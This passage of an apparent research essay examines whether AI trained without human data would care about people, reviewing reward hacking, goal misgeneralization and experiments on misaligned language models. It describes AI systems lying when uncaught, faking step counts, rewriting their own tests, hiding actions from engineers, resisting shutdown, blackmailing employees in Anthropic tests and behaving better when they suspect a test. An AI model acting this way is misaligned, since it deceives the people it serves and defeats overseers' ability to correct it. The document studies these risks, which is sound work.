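the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. When the model writes, it draws its next token from the same probabilities, so its predictions about people double as its behaviour. If people in the training text answer a request for directions politely 95% of the time, a model that predicts them well will also answer politely about 95% of the time. It needs no wish to be polite.

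A reinforcement learning agent can learn to predict the sounds of speech by watching someone speak, but to speak it must send commands to a loudspeaker or a mechanical mouth, and there is no simple way to turn its predictions into those commands. Byrnes thinks people are in the same position and imitate others only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a friend they admire did, but seeing an enemy on a skateboard is more likely to put them off.

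Such an agent learns only facts from watching people. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds him standing there. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Working out what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change that, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

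The agent's wants have to come from its reward, and an ordinary reward, such as a point for each parcel delivered, has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Adding a penalty for bad behaviour helps less than one might expect. Suppose a sales agent gains 1 unit of reward from a successful lie, and loses 10 more if the customer catches it. If a customer catches a share $d$ of its lies, each lie changes the agent's reward by an average of

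$$1 - 10d.$$

The agent does best if it lies only to customers who catch 10% of lies or fewer. If few customers are that careless, it may be honest in 95% of its conversations, and its developers may conclude that it values honesty. Byrnes writes that such training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes attributes most people's concern for others to social drives that more than 95% of us are born with. In his view, these drives are part of the brain's reward function, so helping others and fitting in feel good in themselves. An agent rewarded for delivering parcels or making sales has no equivalent drives. By default, it would therefore be callously indifferent to people and would cooperate only while doing so served its goals.

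This argument links "no human data" to "no regard for humans" far better than the Go result does. It doesn't require the AI to be malicious, and it explains why human data could matter to an AI's goals as well as its skills. Byrnes treats the apparent kindness of today's language models as some evidence that they really are kind, because they inherited their habits from people, who are mostly kind. He would not treat apparent kindness as evidence of real kindness in an agent trained by reinforcement alone.

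The argument depends both on the absence of human data and on developers failing to find a reward that makes an agent care about people. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists, and with it, even an agent trained without human data could care about people. He also thinks human data would not be a lasting protection. In his 2026 essay, he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually rely on systems that search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He expects those systems to be ruthless even if they began as language models.

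Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. A commenter objected that people have made this kind of progress without losing their social instincts, and asked why a good enough imitation of people could not do the same. Byrnes answered that language models imitate what a person knows at a given moment much better than they imitate how a person learns over months.

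The mathematics that AI produced in the autumn of 2026 makes his limit on language models look less secure than it did in February. But solving problems that people have posed is a much smaller achievement than developing a civilization's worth of science in isolation.

### Silver and Sutton's user-guided rewards

Byrnes was answering a proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* about where rewards should come from. There, Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results, because an agent trained that way can't discover strategies the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, that could mean asking people who ate the cake whether it was good, rather than asking an expert to guess from the recipe.

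The world is full of measurable signals, such as profits, exam results and energy use, but a single signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that combines many signals into one reward, depending on what the user has asked for. They give no formula, but in a simple version the reward would be

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n,$$

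where each $s_i$ is a measured signal and each $w_i$ is the weight it receives. Learning then happens on two levels. The agent looks for actions that make $r$ large, while the system adjusts the weights so that the user becomes more satisfied. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of learning without people.

Their main example is a user who asks to become fitter. The reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that it uses only sleep and steps. Divide the number of steps by 10,000 and the hours of sleep by eight, then add half of each result. If the user walks 5,000 steps and sleeps six hours, the agent's reward is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. If the agent persuades the user to walk 10,000 steps and sleep eight hours, the reward is 1. If the user reports feeling exhausted, the weights change.

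Silver defended this idea on DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes reproduces. He discussed a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress as the paperclips piled up and switch to a different combination of signals. He thought this might even be safer than current AI, but he didn't claim to have the answers and said that an enormous amount of research remained.

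### How the fitness reward could fail

Byrnes objects that an agent could hack this reward by increasing it without making anyone fitter. His usual example of reward hacking is a boat in the video game Coast Runners that scored highly by spinning in circles instead of following the race course. Another example is a program that replaces the tests of its own code with a line that always reports success.

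The fitness agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter then registers 40,000 steps a day, the agent's reward for an unchanged user who sleeps six hours is 2 + 0.375 = 2.375, more than twice its reward for real fitness. It could also drug the user to make them sleep longer. A very powerful agent might force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, and stop anyone from turning it off.

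The user's feedback is supposed to prevent this. But after negative feedback about the paint shaker, the system might move all the weight from steps to sleep, which would make the drugs more attractive. Byrnes compares the range of possible weightings to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, where picking a spot cleverly doesn't help. A sufficiently capable agent could also manipulate the feedback itself, by threatening or deceiving the user into giving good ratings.

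With present systems, an engineer who found the counter on the paint shaker would switch the agent off, correct the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the engineer's reaction and avoid it, for example by hiding what it is doing. His objection is therefore about very capable agents, and he goes too far when he denies that Silver's suggestion is even vaguely in the direction of a solution. Unlike a fixed reward, one that changes when users complain lets them correct any mistake they notice, provided the agent cannot stop them. This protection gets weaker as the agent gets more capable.

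Developers could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Elaborate schemes take longer than an hour to produce results, so the agent would have less reason to attempt them. It also could not plan a year's training, and long-term planning is one of the advantages Silver and Sutton hope for. Byrnes thinks this limit is too tight for an AI with general human abilities. Still, a coach that plans an hour at a time could be useful, and a company that cared about safety might accept the loss of long-term planning.

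### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. In one experiment, also described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for.

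The training reward did not distinguish between the two goals. With two keys and five boxes, an agent whose goal is to open boxes and one whose goal is to collect keys will both collect two keys, and if both open what they can, they earn the same reward. Their behaviour differs only when keys are plentiful, which happens only after training. Similarly, the fitness agent might learn the goal of making the user fit or the goal of getting a high reading on the step counter. As long as the counter stays on the user's wrist, the agent's behaviour can look the same with either goal.

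*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to every kind of machine learning, including learning from human data. Its definition requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, but that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. This separates the problem from incompetence, which has different remedies. Better predictions about the world usually make a planning agent more useful, but if it is pursuing the wrong goal, they help it pursue that goal more effectively.

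Byrnes finds the clearest example in people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. They act on what they have learned to value, not on the reward they would get. Some people with alcoholism even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward. We approve of this, but if an AI did the same, its developer would lose a means of controlling it. Reward can correct an agent's values only after it acts, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten the reward.

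So even a perfect measure of human welfare would not guarantee an AI that valued human welfare. The same uncertainty slightly weakens the prediction that an AI would be indifferent to people, because it might accidentally acquire a goal that included them. Byrnes thinks it unlikely that a flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal would cancel each other out. That seems right, because goals can go wrong in many ways and there is no known reason for the two errors to point in opposite directions.

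### Whether agents want their reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that trained agents do not generally try to get reward. Instead, he argues, reward strengthens whatever computations came just before it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments mostly concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later discover that the button produces its reward, but its training has not taught it to care about the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of clearing up rubbish.

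If Turner is right, an AI is less likely to seize control of its own reward than it first seems. But the argument applies less well to systems that maximize reward directly. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter pointed out that tree search does this, and that AlphaGo-style programs combine it with learned habits. Turner's essay had already made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition but needs too much computation for anyone to build.

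AlphaGo-style programs are more of a mixed case than the commenter acknowledged. Their search usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network's prediction of the result, so it often maximizes predicted reward. Predicted and actual reward can differ, as they did when KataGo predicted an almost certain win until one move before it lost a ring of stones. But a program that searches for the highest predicted score is still much closer to a reward maximizer than Turner's robot is.

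Even if Turner is right, his argument offers people little comfort, because a robot that cares about rubbish and not about its button doesn't care about people either. Byrnes's conclusion requires only that the robot's goals leave people out. Turner's account does suggest that developers should worry less about finding a reward that is safe to maximize and more about which computations their training strengthens. An agent that earned its rewards by noticing and relieving people's distress might come to care about the distress itself, but it might equally come to care about the signs of distress.

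### Sympathy without human data

Humans show that a mind can come to care about people without copying them. Our ancestors had no body of human text to imitate. Evolution produced parental love, friendship and guilt by selecting whatever helped genes to spread, a standard that, like the score in a game of Go, does not measure anyone's welfare.

Byrnes accepts the example of human sympathy, since he traces kindness to inborn social drives. He hopes developers can one day copy the part of the brain that produces these drives, but says nobody yet knows how it works. Human sympathy therefore shows that an AI trained without human data could care about people, but it is much weaker evidence that such an AI would.

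Sympathy evolved in ancestors who raised helpless children and depended on relatives and neighbours they lived among for years. Self-play in Go has none of these conditions. A simulated world could include them, but its agents might then become attached only to each other. Human sympathy, too, has often not extended beyond people's own group. Byrnes points out that Europeans in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people already living there, but often killed or enslaved them because that was more profitable. But people also keep unproductive pets and support their retired parents because they like having them around.

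A developer's choice of simulated world is therefore an important decision about an agent's goals. Training an agent with many kinds of partners made it better at cooperating with strangers in the video game Overcooked, but no comparable experiment has shown that such training makes an agent care about them.

### Testing agents in simulation

If nobody can be sure what goals training will produce, developers can at least look for signs of bad ones before they release an agent. They could place it in a simulated world with weaker and less intelligent agents and observe how it treats them. Simulation lets researchers create situations in which the agent would benefit from cruelty, without putting real people at risk. In the sales example, they could give the agent only customers who never catch a lie. An agent that had learned only to avoid getting caught would lie to them, while one that valued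 honesty would not.

The test works only if the agent treats the simulation as it would treat the real world. An agent that could tell the two apart, and wanted its developers to release it, would have a reason to behave well in the test. An agent that had only ever been in simulations might not draw this distinction at first, but it would encounter the difference as soon as it started work in the real world. As with the keys and boxes, kindness to simulated agents might also come from a habit that does not apply to people, such as sparing anything that resembles the agent's training partners. A bad result would therefore be much more informative than a good one.

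Not learning from human behaviour could have some advantages. People lie, bully and bear grudges, and an AI that never read about these things would not pick them up by imitation. Hinton's worry that AI will learn manipulation from Machiavelli would not apply to an AI that had never read him. But such an AI might discover manipulation for itself wherever it brought more reward, as poker programs discover bluffing through self-play. It would also miss the examples of patience and generosity in human writing. Byrnes's argument implies that the AI would have neither human vices nor human virtues, so the absence of human vices does not answer his argument.

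Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no pretraining and no imitation, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by two of its investors, Huang and Lin. Another investor, Lightspeed, does address safety. In *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), it argues that the path of the technology depends heavily on who builds it, and praises Silver for thinking carefully about the effects of powerful systems. Careful builders are better than careless ones, but if Byrnes is right that no one yet knows how to write a suitable reward, careful builders don't know either.

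### Training aimed at human judgement

The method behind AlphaGo Zero could also serve a goal that takes people into account. On 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind announced the program, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. It describes how similar training might make an AI more capable while keeping it faithful to what people want.

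Christiano's starting point was the cycle in which AlphaGo Zero's search and network improve each other. He proposed to replace the network with a policy $A$ that answers questions, and to replace the search with a way of using $A$ many times over. To answer a hard question, the system would split it into easier ones, put each of these to a copy of $A$, and combine the results. Training would then teach $A$ to give the combined answer directly:

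$$A_{k+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(A_k)\big).$$

"Amplify" refers to the slow process with many copies, and "Distill" to the training that lets a single model give the results in one step. An early version might need several copies to consider cost, traffic and flooding separately before it could say whether a town should build a bridge. A later version could give a good answer immediately, and copies of it could then work together on a harder question, such as how to plan the region's transport.

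In Go, the rules determine what counts as an improvement, whereas in Christiano's scheme the standard comes from the starting policy, whose aims should already be close to what people want. He hoped that letting such a policy think for longer would make it both more capable and better aligned with what people want. He didn't think AlphaGo Zero's own search would work for this, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve good aims.

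The scheme works only if each round preserves the policy's aims. If each round had a 1% chance of spoiling them, the chance that they would survive 50 rounds would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. One commenter on the post thought the distillation step was the hardest part to make safe, since ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the new policy shares the aims of the process it imitates. Another noted that the scheme has no equivalent to the correction a Go program gets from winning or losing each game.

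In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky also argued that a system made of well-meaning parts is not always well-meaning as a whole, because each part may do a small calculation without understanding what the whole is for. A clerk who multiplies numbers all day may be helping to design a bridge or a bomb. Christiano would need an extra assumption to rule out such cases, and Yudkowsky did not know what it was.

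The proposal shows that the training cycle is separate from its target, and that people can try to make human judgement the target. It does not prove that AlphaGo-style training can produce an AI that cares about people. In another 2017 post, which a commenter quotes, Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

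### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton has proposed a maternal instinct as the goal to give AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people should not try to dominate an AI that seeks control, and that developers should instead make it want to protect people as a mother protects her child (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He called the mother controlled by her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

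The idea responds directly to Byrnes, because it would make people matter to the AI for their own sake. It also includes a reason for the instinct to last. A mother who could switch off her love for her child would usually refuse, because she doesn't want the child to die, and Hinton expects most caring AI systems to refuse for the same reason. Similarly, a person may avoid an addictive drug to protect what they already value. In a caring AI, this tendency to protect existing values would benefit people.

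But Hinton doesn't specify a reward or a set of training examples that would produce a maternal instinct in an AI, or a test that would show whether an AI had one. Animals evolved maternal care along with cues that direct it at their own young, and those cues can misfire, as when a small bird feeds a cuckoo chick that has pushed the bird's own young out of the nest. Developers would have to specify whom the AI should care for. An AI trained mostly with copies of itself might care for the copies instead of humans.

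They would also have to decide what kind of mother the AI should be. A good mother stops her baby from crawling towards the stairs, but she also expects the baby to grow up. An AI that treated adults as permanent babies might keep them safe but make every important decision for them. Hinton says "most" of the AI mothers would keep the instinct, which leaves open what the others would do and whether the caring ones could stop them.

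### Data for skills and data for goals

Training an AI involves teaching it skills and deciding what goals it should use them for. Developers can use human data for either of these without using it for the other.

| System | Source of its skills | Source of its goal |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | A score that its designers chose |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | A score that its designers chose |
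| Chatbot trained with people's ratings | Mostly human text | Human text and people's ratings |
| Silver and Sutton's proposed agent | Mostly its own experience | Measured signals, which users' feedback combines |

The first AlphaGo and AlphaZero differ greatly in their use of human data, but neither has a goal that involves people. The first AlphaGo learned nothing about human welfare from studying thousands of human games, because the games contained nothing about it. Silver and Sutton's agent would receive little human input, but that input would be about what the user wants. Knowing how much human data a system used is therefore not enough to tell whether its goals take people into account.

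Human text is unusual in supplying both skills and goals. A language model learns social norms along with chemistry, without anyone planning it, because people's writing contains both. An AI that learns chemistry from a simulator does not learn social norms from it, and this part of Byrnes's argument is sound. The AI's developers would have to supply goals separately and deliberately, and competition might tempt them to put this off.

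Developers could still use human judgements to train the goals of an AI that learned its skills without human data. A robot could learn to walk, lift and clean in simulation, without human records, and its developers could then train its goals on the judgements of a thousand households. They would have to find out whether the robot had come to care about the households or only about their approval, but they would have to do the same for a robot that had learned to walk by watching people.

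## What experiments on language models show about human text and misaligned behaviour

Byrnes attributes the apparent kindness of today's language models to the human text they imitate, and he expects agents that learn only from reward to be indifferent to people. Nobody can test this directly, because no general AI trained without human data exists yet. But researchers can train language models further without human examples, or change the text about AI in their training data, and measure whether their behaviour gets better or worse.

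### Two rival predictions

If human text keeps language models behaving well towards people, later training that doesn't involve people should gradually weaken that effect. According to *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, today's models still mostly imitate text, which makes them less inclined to seek power. Reinforcement learning on long tasks would turn them into agents that choose actions for their consequences, which would give them reasons to seek power that a text predictor lacks.

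On a rival view, human text contributes to misaligned behaviour. Novelists have long written about machines that turn on their makers, and safety researchers have described in detail how an AI might deceive its developers or resist being switched off. A language model trained on this text learns to predict it. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI, it may behave like the AIs described in its training text. If so, changing what that text says about AI should change how the model behaves.

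Human text could both protect against misaligned behaviour and encourage it, because it includes first-aid manuals as well as stories like *Frankenstein*, in which a creation turns on its maker. An AI trained without human data would have neither the protection nor the stories.

### Reinforcement learning and refusals

Absolute Zero Reasoner models, which set and solve their own coding puzzles, are a good test of the view that human text protects people. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to several of these models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after self-training. All of them became less safe. The researchers also repeated the training on two of the smaller models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The share of safe answers gradually fell during training, although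 the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting point.

This is what we would expect if human text protects people. Coding puzzles don't reward a model for refusing to help with a crime, so self-training gives it no practice at refusing. But the tests measured whether a model would help a user do harm. A model that answers more of these requests has become less careful or more obedient, which could get somebody hurt. It hasn't begun to act against people for its own purposes, which is what the inference from Go to people predicts.

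Refusals can also drop without any training. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters, which at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. The agent then worked through three rounds of software tasks and wrote itself notes on strategies that had succeeded. With these notes, it refused only 54.4% of the harmful requests. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions, the figure rose to 66.9%. The model's parameters never changed, so it kept everything it had learned from human text. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that training has erased something a model learned from people.

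Other experiments with reinforcement learning had better results. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with a verifier improved reasoning without making the models less safe. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model that had been through little more than pretraining, using a simple, automatically checked reward for handling requests safely and no examples of safe answers. The model became much safer and learned to spot disguised harmful requests, and it refused fewer harmless requests as training continued.

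More reinforcement learning therefore does not always weaken good behaviour, and the effect depends heavily on what the reward covers. Good behaviour may still decay when the reward ignores it, but this happened in only one of the two sets of experiments, and the cause of the difference is unclear.

AlphaAlign is also weaker evidence against Byrnes than it looks. It reports that the model could recognize harmful content early in training, and pretraining is the obvious source of that ability. Reward strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program that had never been trained on text would have no concept of a harmful request for reward to strengthen.

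### Training on a model's own answers

Safety can also decline when a model learns from itself without any reward. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a method in which one language model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request and an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", while the student sees only the request. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and the updated model then takes both roles in the next round.

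In one version of the method, training reduces

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x$ is the request, $f$ is the cue and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are the same. The student therefore learns to answer as if the cue were always there.

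The researchers trained the models on 20 harmful requests, all of which the models had at first refused or answered safely. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests, taken from the SORRY-Bench test. With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Alibaba's Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. The cue "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", did not make the models less safe.

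Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. Suppose a model begins 98% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, which means odds of 49 to 1, and that the cue cuts those odds by a tenth. After one round the share of refusals is still about 97.8%. If the cue has the same effect in every round, the odds after 37 rounds are

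$$49 \times 0.9^{37} \approx 1,$$

and the model refuses only half the time. These numbers are invented, but in the experiment, too, the biggest changes were in the first few words. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects those words, which would explain why so little could undo it.

The effect was stronger in larger models. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion, became somewhat safer. When the researchers replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals, compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

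The published figures are close to a worst case because, for each model, the researchers chose the stage of training at which it scored as most harmful on a separate set of questions while still giving coherent answers. Random harmless requests did not produce the effect, but harmless requests selected by a procedure that used answers from an already misaligned model did. A developer is unlikely to make such a selection by accident.

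Neither view explains this result well, because the training included no stories about hostile AI and no reward that could turn the model into an agent pursuing an outcome. The experiment shows that a model can lose its caution when it learns only from itself, even if every answer it starts from is safe. But SORRY-Bench, like HarmBench, measures willingness to help with harmful requests, not hostility to people.

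### More and less text about AI

To test whether stories about AI cause misbehaviour, researchers have to control what a model reads from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. All four read about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web, but the amount of text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model read the text as it was.
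- The filtered model read text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, as well as passages about evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and other web text took its place.
- A third model read the unfiltered text and extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1% of its training.
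- A fourth read the unfiltered text and a similar number of documents about AI systems behaving well under pressure.

The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned answer always offered something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

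Other AI models wrote the extra documents, averaging about 2,800 of each kind for every question drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts. The tested models might therefore do well on those questions because they had trained on similar cases. As a check, the researchers also used 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, for which no documents were written. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before the models had any training as assistants.

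| Model | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Changing the text changed the answers, and the documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. They reduced misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%, so the improvement extended beyond the cases the documents described.

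The evidence that stories make AI hostile is weaker. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad AI showed no real preference for the misaligned choice, picking it about as often as random guessing would (50% of the time). Those documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

The filtered model is better evidence that the stories cause misaligned behaviour, because it made fewer misaligned choices after training on less text about AI. But Tice and colleagues think it had probably not learned the considerations that lead an AI to deceive its developers. A model that hasn't learned what it could gain by avoiding shutdown may choose the nicer-sounding answer for that reason alone. An AI that reasoned well could work out the advantage even if its training data never mentioned it.

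The four models then went through the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with extra documents about good AI. The model with extra documents about bad AI now did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. But when they added documents about bad AI only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect lasted through the later training.

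The good documents also worked when the researchers added them in the last 1% of pretraining, and their immediate effect was even larger. This is encouraging because developers would not have to restart training from scratch. It also suggests that these tendencies are fairly easy to change, for better or worse.

The models were small, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to train each version more than once. Choosing between two written answers is also much simpler than acting for hours with access to a company's computers.

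### Stories, reasons and the name Claude

Anthropic has tested how text affects what models do when they can act, at least in fictional scenarios. In one test, an AI with access to a company's email reads that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude models from 2025 often tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Teaching Claude Why*.

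The researchers considered three explanations for the model's misaligned behaviour. Training aimed at good behaviour might have rewarded the wrong thing, or training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. They favoured the third explanation, that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had done little to prepare the model to act by itself. Without that preparation, the model may have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI would do in one.

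A related test, which tempted the AI to sabotage research, provides some support for this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have been partly tied to the character its developers had trained it to play. It still misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude.

The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They had a Claude model write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training the model on a large number of these stories and on other documents about the constitution reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

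Good stories help, but this does not prove that bad stories caused the problem. Aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. The filtered model in the pretraining experiment is more direct evidence about the cause, because the researchers removed text instead of adding a remedy.

Another set of experiments compared training a model on examples of good behaviour with training it on examples that also explain the reasons for that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on more examples of this kind reduced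 it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI itself was never tempted. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution.

These gains lasted through reinforcement learning, and models that started with the constitution documents ended up better than those that did not. But the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it could be expected to preserve good behaviour. The result therefore does not refute the idea that reinforcement learning wears away what a model learned from text. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in tasks that encourage doing so.

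Training can also improve a test score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitations of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2026, seven months after the encouraging results with stories and advice, Lindsey (2026) still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research into how models work internally at Anthropic, the company that reported the better results. This assessment is compatible with those results, because some kinds of training can carry over to new situations even if most do not.

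### What models say, what they do and what they want

A model's remarks about people, such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner's about "less intelligent humans", are weak evidence of how it will treat them. The two-choice questions in the pretraining experiment are only slightly better evidence, because the model had to choose an action but not carry it out.

The blackmail test comes closer to real behaviour, but its setting is fictional, and a model may notice this. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI compared tests with real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI thinks test scores remain useful for comparing models. The scores are less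 reliable as estimates of how often a model will misbehave.

Lindsey mentions misbehaviour outside fiction, including AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents show that AI can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. Researchers have often read an AI's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

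A harmful action alone does not establish whether the AI was pursuing a stable goal or playing a role. A stable goal should persist when the AI's name or setting changes. An AI that wanted above all to avoid shutdown should act much the same whether it is called Claude or something else, and it should look for other ways to keep running when blackmail is not available. The effects of names and stories seem more consistent with a role that the model picked up from text.

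The Claude models don't seem to have fully taken on the good role either. After training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that knowing how Claude should think is different from consistently thinking that way. It doesn't show that the model had secret beliefs, since both answers are just text.

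A model playing a role can do as much damage, while the role lasts, as a model pursuing a goal. For example, a model playing a villain can send real blackmail if it has access to a real email account. But roles are easier to correct than goals, because different text or a different name may be enough to change them, and a model that is only playing a part has no lasting reason to resist the correction.

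Researchers disagree about how long it will remain useful to think of models as simulating characters. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong essay, argues that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning do more than simulate a character, so a theory of characters should not be assumed to apply to them. The essay concedes that Claude has kept a somewhat similar character through such training. If reinforcement learning gradually replaces roles with stable goals, evidence about how stories influence today's models will become less relevant to later ones.

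### The missing comparison

All the models in these experiments were pretrained on human text. Even the filtered model was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens from the web, and the AI models that wrote the extra stories and documents had learned to write from people. None of the experiments comes close to isolating the effect of having no human data, which would require comparing two AI systems with similar abilities and rewards, only one of which had learned from people.

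The tests also depend on human data. An AI that had never learned from people could not read an email about an affair, and it would not know that a secret can be used for blackmail. If it scored zero on the blackmail test, the reason would be ignorance. To study such an AI, researchers would need tests without language, perhaps in simulated worlds.

The experiments give some evidence about whether particular changes make misaligned behaviour more or less likely. In the pretraining experiment, less text about AI and more text about good AI both reduced misaligned choices. We can't conclude that removing all human text would also reduce them, because the filter targeted the text most likely to contain bad examples of AI and left in nearly everything people had written about how to treat each other. Removing the rest could easily increase misaligned choices.

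The results of self-training suggest that good behaviour learned from people can be fragile when later training does not maintain it. Because these results are about losing that behaviour, they don't show how an AI that never had it would start out. They are more relevant to language models that gradually stop depending on human text, as Hinton expects them to.

Researchers could run a better test with present methods. They could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another mostly on mathematics, science and computer code, with as little as possible about how people treat each other. They could then give both the same reinforcement learning, rewarding results regardless of how the models treated people. If the second model treated people worse even though it understood the situation equally well, that would support Byrnes's view that human text supplies regard for people as well as knowledge.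 The second model would still have learned its language from people, so the experiment could show only how behaviour changes when a model is trained on less human text about social life.

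## Whether an AI indifferent to people would act against them

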